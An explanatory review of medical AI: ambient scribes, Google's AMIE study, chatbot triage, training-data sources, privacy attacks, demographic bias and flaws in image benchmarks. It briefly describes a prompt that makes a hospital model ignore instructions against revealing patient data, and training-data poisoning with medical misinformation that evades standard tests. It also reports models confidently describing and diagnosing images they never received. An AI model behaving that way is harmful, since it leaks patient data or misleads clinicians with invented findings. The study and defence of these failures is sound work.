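An *ambient scribe* is software that records a consultation and writes the note. Speech recognition turns the conversation into text, and a language model arranges the medically relevant parts under the usual headings, such as history, examination and plan. The clinician then corrects and signs the note. This differs from dictation, in which the doctor decides every word. *Beyond human ears* cites one health system in which more than 7,000 physicians used scribes in over 2.5 million visits within 14 months.

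Because a scribe interprets the conversation, it can make mistakes that dictation software cannot. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* lists three: leaving things out, attributing a statement to the wrong person and making things up. For example, if a patient says "my brother had a stroke at 50", a scribe could record a stroke in the patient's own history, and later doctors might treat the patient accordingly. A clinician can spot a false stroke by reading the draft, but has to remember the conversation to notice that a penicillin allergy is missing.

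Studies of digital scribes can overstate the time saved if they lack a comparison group. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users cut their time on notes from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit. Colleagues who did not use the scribe went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes over the same period, so the scribe can account for only about 12 seconds of the users' 30-second reduction. A study of 19 enthusiastic users in the same review found a saving of 1.8 minutes per visit, but it compared them only with their own earlier times.

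The largest controlled study in these reviews followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted scribes. Adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation than the others for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, or about 3% of the day. Their total time in the record system fell by only 13.4 minutes, so other work on the computer seems to have taken up some of the saving. They also saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

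In emergency departments, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* compared 10,336 visits with and without a scribe. Documentation took 72.6 seconds less per visit with a scribe, a 28% reduction, which would save about 24 minutes over a shift of 20 patients. The study did not assign scribes at random, so clinicians who expected to benefit may have been more likely to use them. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that documentation took up 11.2% of the time in simulated primary care visits with a scribe and 36.3% without one, but total visit time was not significantly shorter.

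Randomised evidence is stronger on how clinicians feel. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review, describes a randomised trial of two AI scribes, DAX and Nabla. On a well-being questionnaire, clinicians with DAX scored 2.8 points higher and those with Nabla 2.7 points higher. DAX also reduced the workload clinicians reported. Listening to a patient is easier when not typing, so a clinician may find the day less draining without finishing it much earlier.

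Errors in notes are harder to measure than time, because someone has to compare the note with the conversation. The same review reports that earlier reviewers asked for more work on the quality of notes because of invented and omitted content. Agweyu and colleagues cite a small randomised trial in Japan that compared clinicians' own notes with notes drafted by a language model and checked by a clinician. The model-drafted notes were better on every quality measure, with no loss of accuracy.

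Checking can use up all the time that drafting saves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 drafted reports for patients with chronic illnesses. They changed only 8.3% of the content on average and found no dangerous errors, but they did not think the drafts saved them time, because they were responsible for every line and so checked every line. The pilot was tiny, and the drafts drew on device readings and medication lists as well as dialogue. Still, the problem applies to any note that a clinician has to sign. A clinician who skips the check to save time risks automation bias.

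### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) interviews patients by text chat and suggests diagnoses. The version in its first clinic study ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, with no medical fine-tuning. Between messages, the software updates a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses, a list of missing information and a draft plan. It uses these to choose the next question. If migraine and sinusitis are both possible diagnoses, for example, it might ask about a blocked nose. Before giving its assessment, it repeats its summary to the patient and asks for corrections.

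*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. One hundred patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and 98 attended the appointment. Their clinicians received the transcript, a summary and the list of possible diagnoses. *The Lancet* later published the study, as Google announced in October 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*).

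A physician watched every chat live over a video call, with instructions to stop it if, for instance, the patient became distressed or the conversation could lead to harm. No physician had to stop any of the 100 chats, though the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. On three occasions the physician added or corrected something, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats.

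Eight weeks later, three internists established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities in 90% of cases, among its first three in 75% and its top choice in 56%. Other physicians rated the diagnoses and plans of AMIE and the clinicians without being told whose they were. Their ratings did not differ significantly for the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

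The comparison favoured AMIE in one way, because the clinicians had its list of diagnoses before they saw the patient. The two sets of diagnoses were therefore not independent. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, which usually rested on a clinician's judgement. If AMIE's list influenced the clinician, it also influenced the standard the team used to score AMIE. The effect may be small, since 16 of the 60 clinician surveys came from clinicians who had not had time to read the transcript or summary. The comparison also put AMIE at a disadvantage because it could not examine patients.

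The patients were also a selected group. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the team excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Participants needed English and a computer, and they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. The team had to withdraw two patients who, during the chat, turned out to want to discuss a pregnancy or a mental health problem that the booking did not mention. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chat led to better appointments. A physician also watched each chat, which saves no labour, whereas Moor and colleagues hoped that such chatbots would reduce or even remove the need for human experts.

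### When patients use chatbots on their own

Nearly a quarter of the patients in the AMIE study had already used a chatbot for their own health. Outside a study, no doctor supervises these conversations, and nobody has screened out the emergencies. *ChatGPT Health Missed Over Half of Medical Emergencies in AI Triage Test*, in MedBound Times, reports a *Nature Medicine* study that tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health on medical scenarios. In 52% of the cases that physicians judged to be emergencies, it recommended less urgent care, such as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

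It did well on familiar emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. It did worse on diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and on the early stages of respiratory failure. Both can start with symptoms that sound ordinary, such as thirst or tiredness. People at home most need advice in these cases, because the danger is harder to recognise than in a stroke that causes a drooping face and slurred speech.

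The test measured the chatbot alone, not how well people could use it. A scenario includes the relevant facts, but a frightened or tired person may mention the thirst and leave out the fast breathing. The person must then judge the answer, and Brodeur and colleagues cite evidence that patients cannot always tell adequate medical advice from inadequate advice. Questions like AMIE's could bring out a missing symptom, but its clinic study cannot show whether it would recognise an emergency, because the clinic had already sent patients with emergencies elsewhere.

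## Where the training data come from and whom they leave out

A generalist model needs far more data, from more modalities and hospitals, than a specialist model, which can learn from a few thousand labelled images of one kind from one hospital. Self-supervised learning removes most of the labelling work, but developers still have to obtain the data, which is difficult because medical records are private.

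Moor and colleagues cite a study of language models that recommended 20 training tokens for every parameter. By that rule, a model with 4 billion parameters would need 80 billion tokens, as many as NYU Langone took from its hospital records for Lang1, and a model with 27 billion parameters would need 540 billion. Developers have trained good models with fewer tokens, and those who start from a general model get much of the total from the internet.

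The internet has few CT scans, and medical image collections are much smaller than collections of ordinary pictures. According to *Foundation models for radiology* (De Almeida, Cerdá Alberich and colleagues, 2025), the largest chest X-ray collection has a few hundred thousand images, while ImageNet, a public set of everyday pictures, has over 14 million and Meta's private collections have billions.

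### The main sources

Most academic work relies on a few public research collections. The sizes below come from de Almeida and colleagues; Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*; and Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*.

| Collection | Origin | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | One Boston hospital | 377,110 chest X-rays, 65,379 patients |
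| MIMIC-IV-ED | The same hospital's emergency department | 418,007 records, 201,213 patients |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 224,313 chest X-rays, 64,539 patients |
| PadChest | One Spanish hospital | About 161,000 chest X-rays, 67,600 patients |
| EMBED | Four hospital sites in Atlanta | 480,323 mammograms, 23,253 patients |
| CT-RATE | Istanbul | Over 25,000 CT studies |
| UK Biobank (imaging) | British volunteers | Heart, abdominal and brain MRI, planned for up to 100,000 people |

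These collections leave out many patients. In the version of MIMIC-CXR that Yang and colleagues used, 61% of the images came from white patients, 16% from Black patients and 3% from Asian patients. None came from anyone under 18, and CheXpert had only 103 such images. CheXzero's X-ray training data came from MIMIC-CXR alone, so they included no images from children. UK Biobank recruited volunteers aged 40 to 69, who are healthier on average than the British population. Moor and colleagues wanted such efforts extended to underrepresented countries.

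Hospital archives are larger. The Michigan team had 961,683 scans for Neuro-VL, and the Mayo Clinic supplied 2.4 million chest X-ray studies for MAIRA-X. An archive includes everyone the hospital scans, but it leaves out people who live too far away or can't get care there.

Published papers are a third source. BiomedCLIP learned from about 15 million pairs of figures and captions in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. Articles cover many diseases and countries, but authors pick striking images, so normal scans are scarce.

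Companies also pool records from many hospitals. Epic, whose record software many American hospitals use, combines de-identified records from its customers in a database called Cosmos, which covers about 300 million patients. Outsiders cannot download it, so they can't easily check the training data of models built on it.

### From hospital archive to training set

The hospital first needs a legal basis for using the records. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) compares the American and European rules. Under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, a hospital can de-identify data in two ways. A qualified expert can determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, or the hospital can remove 18 categories of identifier, such as names and phone numbers. With the second method, the hospital must also have no actual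 knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. HIPAA does not restrict data that meet either standard, so the hospital can share them without asking the patients.

European law is stricter. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts only anonymous data. If a hospital replaces each name with a code, the records generally still count as personal data. Health data also get extra protection.

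Patients' consent can also be out of date. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital whose patients agreed to medical research. Years later, the hospital contributes their notes and scans to a general-purpose commercial model. Some patients then withdraw consent, but their data have already influenced the model's parameters, and simply deleting the data cannot undo that.

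The next step is to remove identifiers. Software has to distinguish a patient called Parkinson from a patient with Parkinson's disease. MIMIC's curators also shift all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, which hides the real dates but keeps the intervals, so a model can still learn that a scan came three weeks after an operation.

Images are harder to anonymise because anatomy is distinctive. *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a neural network can check whether two chest X-rays taken years apart show the same patient. Someone with a named X-ray could therefore look for that person's other images in a de-identified collection. The paper studies the related risk that a public model trained to match images with reports could help someone link an unnamed image to its report.

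Aggressively removing identifying details from patient data can make the data less useful. *A Utility-preserving De-identification Pipeline for Cross-hospital Radiology Data Sharing* (2026) treats this as an open problem and tests its method by training models to write reports from chest X-rays.

Developers then have to match images to reports. The software must replace the examination number with the same code in both files, or the link is lost. One report often covers more than one image (MIMIC-CXR has about 1.7 per examination), so a sentence about something visible only from the side may be paired with a frontal view.

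Hospitals also record data in different units. One may record a glucose level as 126 milligrams per decilitre and another may record the same level as 7.0 millimoles per litre. A model that receives only the number would treat 7.0 as dangerously low. Chest X-ray datasets also use different sets of labels. CheXpert has 14, VinDr, a Vietnamese collection, has 27, and PadChest has 174, so developers who combine them have to decide which labels mean the same thing.

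### Sending the model to the data

*Federated training* lets hospitals train a model together without pooling their records. A coordinator sends each hospital a copy of the model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' data and returns the changed parameters, which the coordinator averages and sends out for another round. Hospitals with more data usually count for more in the average. For example, if a parameter starts at 0.50, a hospital with 8,000 scans moves it to 0.60, and one with 2,000 scans moves it to 0.30, the new value is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.54.

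Federated training saves the legal work of moving records but creates other burdens. A model with 4 billion parameters takes up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If 20 hospitals each download and upload it 100 times, they transfer 32 terabytes. Sending only a LoRA correction 2% as large would cut that to 0.64 terabytes. Each hospital also needs computers that can train the model and staff to convert its data to the shared format. Nobody can inspect all the data together to find errors. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, a review, describes federated training as promising but technically challenging for models this complex.

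De Almeida and colleagues present the position of the AI for Health Imaging network, which connects five large research consortia funded by the European Union. They argue that foundation models often perform better on data from new hospitals, but will not remove bias or stay accurate indefinitely on their own. They want hospitals to form a decentralised system that keeps testing and retraining models after release. They also recommend open, well-documented datasets with a balanced mix of patients.

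Parts of such a system already exist. Cancer Image Europe is a federated network for cancer images. In RACOON, a German network, hospitals with strong computing facilities train models and those with weaker ones validate them, so a small hospital can take part. The paper is a set of recommendations, and it acknowledges that the framework does not guarantee a solution. It doesn't measure how much accuracy a federated generalist model gains or loses.

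Federated training also doesn't stop the finished model from revealing its training data. Knolle and colleagues point out that the attacks they tested work on the finished model, so it makes no difference where the records were kept during training.

### Models that repeat their training data

*Memorisation* means that a model can reproduce specific content from its training data. Some memorisation is useful, such as accurate recall of a guideline. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gave models a short passage from a training document to continue and counted how often the output matched the original for 30 tokens in a row. With 50-token passages from MIMIC's hospital notes, the medical model Me-LLaMA's output matched 15.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for Llama 2, a general model without the same medical training.

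The same team then fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. Its first diagnosis was right 54.8% of the time, up from 48.6%. When given 500 tokens of a training record, the model reproduced a 30-token run in 28.2% of cases, compared with 7.2% before fine-tuning. Hospital notes contain a lot of standard wording that a model can guess, so raw counts overstate how much it has memorised.

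Names and dates are harder to guess. Across 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 identifiers: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The team had deliberately left identifiers in the records, so this is what a model can leak when de-identification fails completely.

The study also gives reasons to doubt that de-identification is enough. Reviewers read 200 outputs that overlapped heavily with the original notes and found 30 identifiers that an automatic detection tool had missed, though 23 of them gave only the patient's sex, which is not among HIPAA's 18 categories. They also found 98 other sensitive details, including substance abuse and family trauma, that standard de-identification doesn't cover.

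A model trained on coded records can reveal a diagnosis without repeating any text. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested EHRMamba2, a model that continues patient records, on patients from its own training data. The researchers gave it part of a record, without the codes directly related to a sensitive condition, and checked whether it added that condition in more than 30% of its continuations. It never did when given only the patient's age, but when given 50 codes it did so for 202 patients in the mental health test, and 72% of those predictions were right.

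A model can predict a diagnosis correctly without having memorised the patient's record. The model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, which is reasonable medical inference. It also predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record showed little more than falls and a short emergency visit. To distinguish inference from memorisation, the team changed the patient's age and ran the model again. If a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model has probably memorised one person. In the two cases they illustrate, the predictions held for people of similar ages, which suggests the model had learned general patterns.

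### Who is most exposed

The same team ran a *membership inference attack*, an attempt to determine whether a particular person's data were in the training set. Membership can be sensitive, since learning that someone is in a training set of cancer patients reveals that they have cancer. Across 10,000 patients, the attack did little better than chance.

Averages of this kind can hide serious risks to individuals, as Knolle and colleagues showed with seven medical datasets. For each dataset they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so about 100 models had learned from any given record and 100 had not. Models tend to be slightly more confident about records they trained on. The team measured how well an attacker could use this to tell the two sets of models apart:

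AUC = Φ( (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of confidence (on a log-odds scale) for models trained on the record, and m₂ and s₂ are the same for the other models. Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. Suppose that for an unusual X-ray, the models trained on it have a mean of 3 (95% confidence) and the others have a mean of 1 (73%), with both standard deviations equal to 1. The AUC is then Φ(1.41), or 0.92. For a typical X-ray, the means might differ by only 0.1, which gives an AUC of 0.53.

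In every dataset, a small number of patients were highly exposed even though the attack did barely better than guessing overall. Larger models exposed more people. Among the skin photographs, no images had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest model, but one in ten did with the largest.

Patients from small groups were often the most exposed. In the emergency records, the share of people insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, was 2.3 times as high among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset. For mammograms with suspicious findings, the ratio was nearly 13, although the models were trained only to classify breast density.

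The attacker must already have at least part of the person's record, which limits the danger. The models were specialist classifiers, and Knolle and colleagues have not yet applied the method to models that generate text or images.

Image generators can leak patient data more directly, by copying scans they were trained on. *RELICT-NI* reports that 90% of the head CT scans one generator produced were replicas of training scans, compared with 10% of the blood vessel scans another produced. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) describes a larger evaluation in which nearly 70% of generated samples were copies of a patient's data. A hospital that shares synthetic scans to protect privacy may therefore be sharing copies of real patients' scans.

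The strongest known protection is *differential privacy*. During training, the software limits how much any record can change the parameters and adds random noise. The privacy setting, ε, caps how much one record can affect the result. At ε = 1, including a record makes any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions. Stronger settings made the attacks less successful in Knolle and colleagues' tests. But the protection is weaker for a patient with many scans, unless the developer counts all of that patient's scans as one record.

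Knolle and colleagues cite work in which differential privacy reduced accuracy only slightly, but they also expect an unavoidable trade-off for rare diseases. Both can be true because average accuracy depends mostly on common cases. To recognise a rare disease, a model may have to learn from a handful of unusual patients, and differential privacy limits how much it can learn from so few.

### Data from current patients, and false data

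A deployed system can reveal private information about people who were never in its training data, because it works with live records. Moor and colleagues imagine a hospital model instructed not to reveal patient information to unauthorised users, but a malicious user could write a prompt that makes it ignore those instructions. A system that retrieves similar past cases and adds them to the prompt might also repeat details from them. It is safer for the record system to block access to records the user may not read than to rely on an instruction to the model.

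Leaks can also happen without an attack. In another scenario from Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, a vendor has fine-tuned a note-writing model on discharge summaries that still contain names. A doctor accepts the model's suggested line about a cardiology appointment, which puts another patient's name and phone number into the chart. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary data breaches are often an easier way to obtain records.

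False information can also get into a model through its training data, because anyone can publish medical claims on the internet. Researchers reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that replacing a tiny share of a language model's training text with medical misinformation made it more likely to give harmful answers. Standard medical tests would not have exposed the problem, because the corrupted models did as well on them as clean ones. A program that checked the models' answers against a knowledge graph caught most of the harmful content.

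### Gaps between patient groups

Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero on five X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, focusing on *underdiagnosis*, which means wrongly labelling a sick patient as healthy. In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, Black patients and adults under 40, and higher still for Black women. The rate was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80.

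In the Spanish collection, the rate of missed findings differed between men and women by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of the 48 findings measured. The largest gap was 24 points, for multiple nodules. The rate differed between adults under 40 and those over 80 by more than 20 points for 45 of the 48. The largest age gap was 100 points, for tracheostomy tubes (breathing tubes through the neck), but only 163 images showed one, so a few patients could account for it.

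On 666 Stanford images, CheXzero was about as accurate overall as three radiologists but had larger gaps between groups. The comparison is weaker for race because only about 5% of the whole Stanford collection comes from Black patients. If the test set has the same mix, about 36 of its images are from Black patients.

CheXzero's internal features also contain demographic information. A simple classifier trained on them identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while radiologists looking at the same X-rays did little better than guessing. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model may use this information as a shortcut, though the result shows only that the features contain it. Using a single cut-off for all groups may also explain part of the gaps in underdiagnosis, since groups with more underdiagnosis had fewer false alarms. A separate cut-off for each group could narrow the gaps,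 but lowering a group's cut-off would also give it more false alarms.

Learning without expert labels did not reliably narrow the gaps between patient groups. CheXzero, which learned this way, had smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR than a model trained with labels, but the model trained with labels generally had smaller gaps on the other four collections. In an earlier study, *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues tested a different chest X-ray model on 127,118 images. According to de Almeida and colleagues, that model was worse at recognising normal X-rays in women and fluid around the lungs in Black patients.

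Changing the prompt has had mixed results. When Yang and colleagues added the patient's sex, age or race to CheXzero's prompt, the gaps shrank for lung opacity and for normal X-rays but not for pneumonia. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published cases, each presented with eight combinations of race and sex. Because the rest of each case stayed the same, real differences between patients could not explain differences in accuracy. With a basic prompt, ten comparisons showed significant differences, and four of these showed lower accuracy for Black patients. With a prompt to reason step by step, none did. Newer models have since replaced all three, and a lack of significant differences doesn't prove that the bias has gone.

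Broader training data help only partly. De Almeida and colleagues cite a systematic study in which neither more pretraining data nor fine-tuning on balanced data removed bias by sex and race. They also cite a test of RETFound in an Asian population, where it did no better than models pretrained on ordinary photographs. Broader data would also require more patients from small groups to contribute their records. Knolle and colleagues warn that these patients may become less willing to contribute if models work poorly for them and expose their data more.

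## Testing a model that accepts open-ended requests

People can find a gap in a model's performance between patient groups only by testing it on each group. This is laborious for a specialist model and may be impossible for a generalist one, because users keep inventing tasks that nobody has tested.

### Validating a specialist device

Developers validate a specialist device for its *intended use*, the stated purpose, users and patients for which a regulator authorises it. This can be very narrow. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) describes a hypothetical skin cancer program for dermatology residents at German university hospitals, who use one model of iPhone to photograph suspicious spots on patients referred by general practitioners. To validate it, the developer would collect cases that fit this description, establish the right answer for each (by biopsy, for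 example) and calculate the program's error rate for that task in that population.

If the program makes no mistakes in 300 cases, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below about 1%. A program with a 1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting all 300 right. As a rule of thumb, n cases without an error put the upper limit on the error rate at 3/n. If the program made three mistakes, the developer would need about 775 cases to support the same claim.

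Suppose a hospital wants the same assurance for a generalist model that reads scans. Counting only 50 findings, scanners from 4 makers and 5 patient groups, there are 1,000 combinations, so a test with 300 cases of each needs 300,000 cases. To measure how often the model misses a finding, the developer needs 300 patients who have it in each combination. If the finding appears on one scan in 100, the developer must search 30,000 scans per combination. For rare diseases, enough cases may not exist.

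Even a very good model would fail parts of this test by chance. With a true error rate of 0.1% in every combination, it would make at least one mistake in about 260 of the 1,000 combinations, and each of those would need more cases. The 300,000 cases also cover only one kind of request. Users can ask the model to measure a tumour, compare two scans or explain a result to a patient, and they can word each request in many ways.

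### Sampling tasks

A medical exam covers a sample of the subject, and examiners assume that a candidate who does well on the sample will manage the rest. Developers could test a model the same way, by drawing 300 requests at random from those that users actually make. If the model gets them all right, its average error rate across all requests is probably below 1%, whatever the tasks are.

A model's average error rate can be low even if it always fails at a rare task. If a task makes up one request in 1,000, the model could get it wrong every time and raise the average error rate by only 0.1 percentage points. A random sample of 300 requests would have about a 26% chance of including that task at all.

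Statisticians can get an estimate for each combination by *borrowing strength*, which means combining its own few results with the results from all the others. One simple version is:

estimate = (errors in this combination + k × average error rate) / (cases in this combination + k)

Here k sets how much weight the other combinations get. It should be large if error rates barely differ between combinations and small if they differ a lot. Suppose the average error rate is 2% and k is 100. A combination with one error in 20 cases has a raw error rate of 5%, but the formula gives (1 + 2)/120, or 2.5%. If the combinations are alike, 2.5% is the better guess, because 20 cases are too few to rely on. But if the model gets one finding wrong 20% of the time, it would make about 4 errors in 20 cases, and the formula would give (4 + 2)/120, or 5%, a quarter of the true rate.

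The method therefore assumes that untested tasks resemble tested ones and that future requests will resemble the sampled ones. The second assumption will become less reliable as users discover what else the model can do. A US Food and Drug Administration proposal to assess models by competency also relies on results from one task carrying over to another.

There is some evidence against the first assumption. García-Hidalgo (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models the January 2026 Spanish exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best configuration answered 94.8% of 839 questions correctly, but the questions people found hard were often not the ones the models got wrong. The correlation between difficulty for people and for models was 0.40, compared with 0.63 in a simulation where the models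 were simply better than people by a uniform amount. Knowing which questions doctors find hard would therefore give an examiner only a rough idea of where the models will fail. The study covers only one year's exams, and the models made few errors to compare. Performance is also uneven in imaging, where BiomedCLIP did far better on breast ultrasound than on liver ultrasound.

### Right answers without the image

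Sampling tasks also works only if each test measures the skill it is meant to measure. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) checked this for questions about medical images. They took multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) and *JAMA* that pair a short case description with one or more images, and removed the images. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *NEJM* questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* ones.

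A good case description can point to the diagnosis, so that result alone does not prove a flaw. The team therefore selected 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many consisted of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Guessing among the five options would score 20%. The table gives percentage accuracy on these questions with the answer options in their original order and then shuffled.

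| Model | Image, original order | Image, shuffled | No image, original order | No image, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 70.9 | 37.7 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 70.3 | 37.1 | 33.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 37.7 | 31.4 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 58.9 | 55.4 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 46.9 | 3.4 | 0.6 |

Four of the five models scored well above chance on images they never received. GPT-4o usually refused to answer, which is what a doctor would want, so it scored 3.4%, the lowest of the five.

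*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Stanford, found the same problem in newer models. It tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their normal scores on average, and the medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer without them. The models also described the missing images in detail. When the team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent images of five kinds, 200 times each, it reported diseases far more often than normal results. Melanoma and a major type of heart attack were among the most common diagnoses. If a patient's skin photograph failed to upload, the model might diagnose cancer without anyone noticing that the file was missing.

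*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation for why a model asked about a missing image tends to describe a disease. People usually ask about an image because there is something to see in it, so a model that guesses the image's contents from the question will tend to guess a disease. Training does little to discourage this, because a model can ignore the image and still have a loss close to the minimum. More data of the same kind would not help.

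Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from a public set of chest X-ray questions and fine-tuned a small language model on the remaining text. On held-out questions, it beat the frontier models, which had the X-rays, and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. The small model had never processed an X-ray, so it must have learned patterns in how the questions and options were written.

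As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. This removed 74% of the image questions in MedXpertQA, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 65.5% to 41.1%. The method removes too many questions, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions by luck. The remaining questions are also those on which the models guessed wrong, so scores would fall even for a model that used every image properly. The team warns against treating the new scores as absolute measures. The method is more useful for comparing models, and it changed their ranking on two of the three benchmarks.

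Models can still use images. GPT-5 scored 29 points higher with the images on the 175 hard questions. But a vision-language model's benchmark score means little without the same model's score with the images removed.

### Familiar options and leaked questions

Shuffling the answer options should make no difference, because the right answer stays the same. Without the image, shuffling lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 percentage points, or ten questions out of 175. With the image, most scores rose slightly. The effect is real but fairly small, and it appears mainly when the model lacks better information.

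A second change to the options had a larger effect. Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. With the image, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, as expected when the wrong answers are easier to rule out. Without the image, it fell from 37.7% to 20%, the level of chance. The original options must have been helping the model reach the right answer, perhaps because the same question was in its training data.

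The team then replaced the image in 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. A model that had memorised the old answers would do badly on these questions, but some of the new images may also have been harder to interpret, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge.

Leaked test questions are hard to detect directly, because companies do not publish their training data, which can run to trillions of tokens. Asadi and colleagues found an indirect sign of leakage when they named the benchmark in the prompt and the models' accuracy rose. The name adds no medical information, so it should help only a model that has learned something about that benchmark.

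Leaked questions can't explain every high score. The models that took the January 2026 Spanish exams were released before the exams took place, and the best scored 94.8%. Exam questions have become easy for these models. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the company's Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA, so the test can no longer be used to rank the best models.

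Exams also leave out much of what doctors do. *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026) reports a study that tested several models on 29 case descriptions. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis but poor at keeping a broad list of possibilities while the facts were still coming in. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical Foundation Models* (González Zazueta, López Covarrubias and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 evaluations of models that work on clinical text. None fully covered all six of its criteria, which included clinical usefulness and safety.

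### Radiology's Last Exam

Harder, private tests avoid some of these faults. For *Radiology's Last Exam* (RadLE), a group at Ashoka University in India collected 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, each with a single clear diagnosis, and used reverse image search to check that they were not online. Doctors and models had to name the diagnosis without a list of options. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported the first results in September 2025. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees averaged 45%, while GPT-5 scored 30% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

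In November 2025 the same group tested Gemini 3 Pro on the same cases, and it became the first general model to beat the trainees. It scored 51% through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through Google's programming interface (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*).

A second version followed in 2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. Readers rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4 and can answer "I don't know". A right answer at top confidence earns full points, a wrong answer at the same confidence loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

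The maximum score is ten points a case. A model that answered all 200 cases at top confidence and got 60% right would score 1,200 − 800 = 400. If it had said "I don't know" in half of the 80 cases it got wrong, it would have scored 800, more than any model did. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro almost matched the radiologists. Most of the remaining gap in scores therefore comes from overconfidence, a much more specific weakness than the 2025 results suggested.

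RadLE is a poor guide to performance in ordinary radiology work. It uses cases chosen for their difficulty, and in the first version the readers had one image and no patient history. A radiologist normally has the whole scan, the reason for it and often an earlier scan to compare with it. The human score also comes from a small panel.

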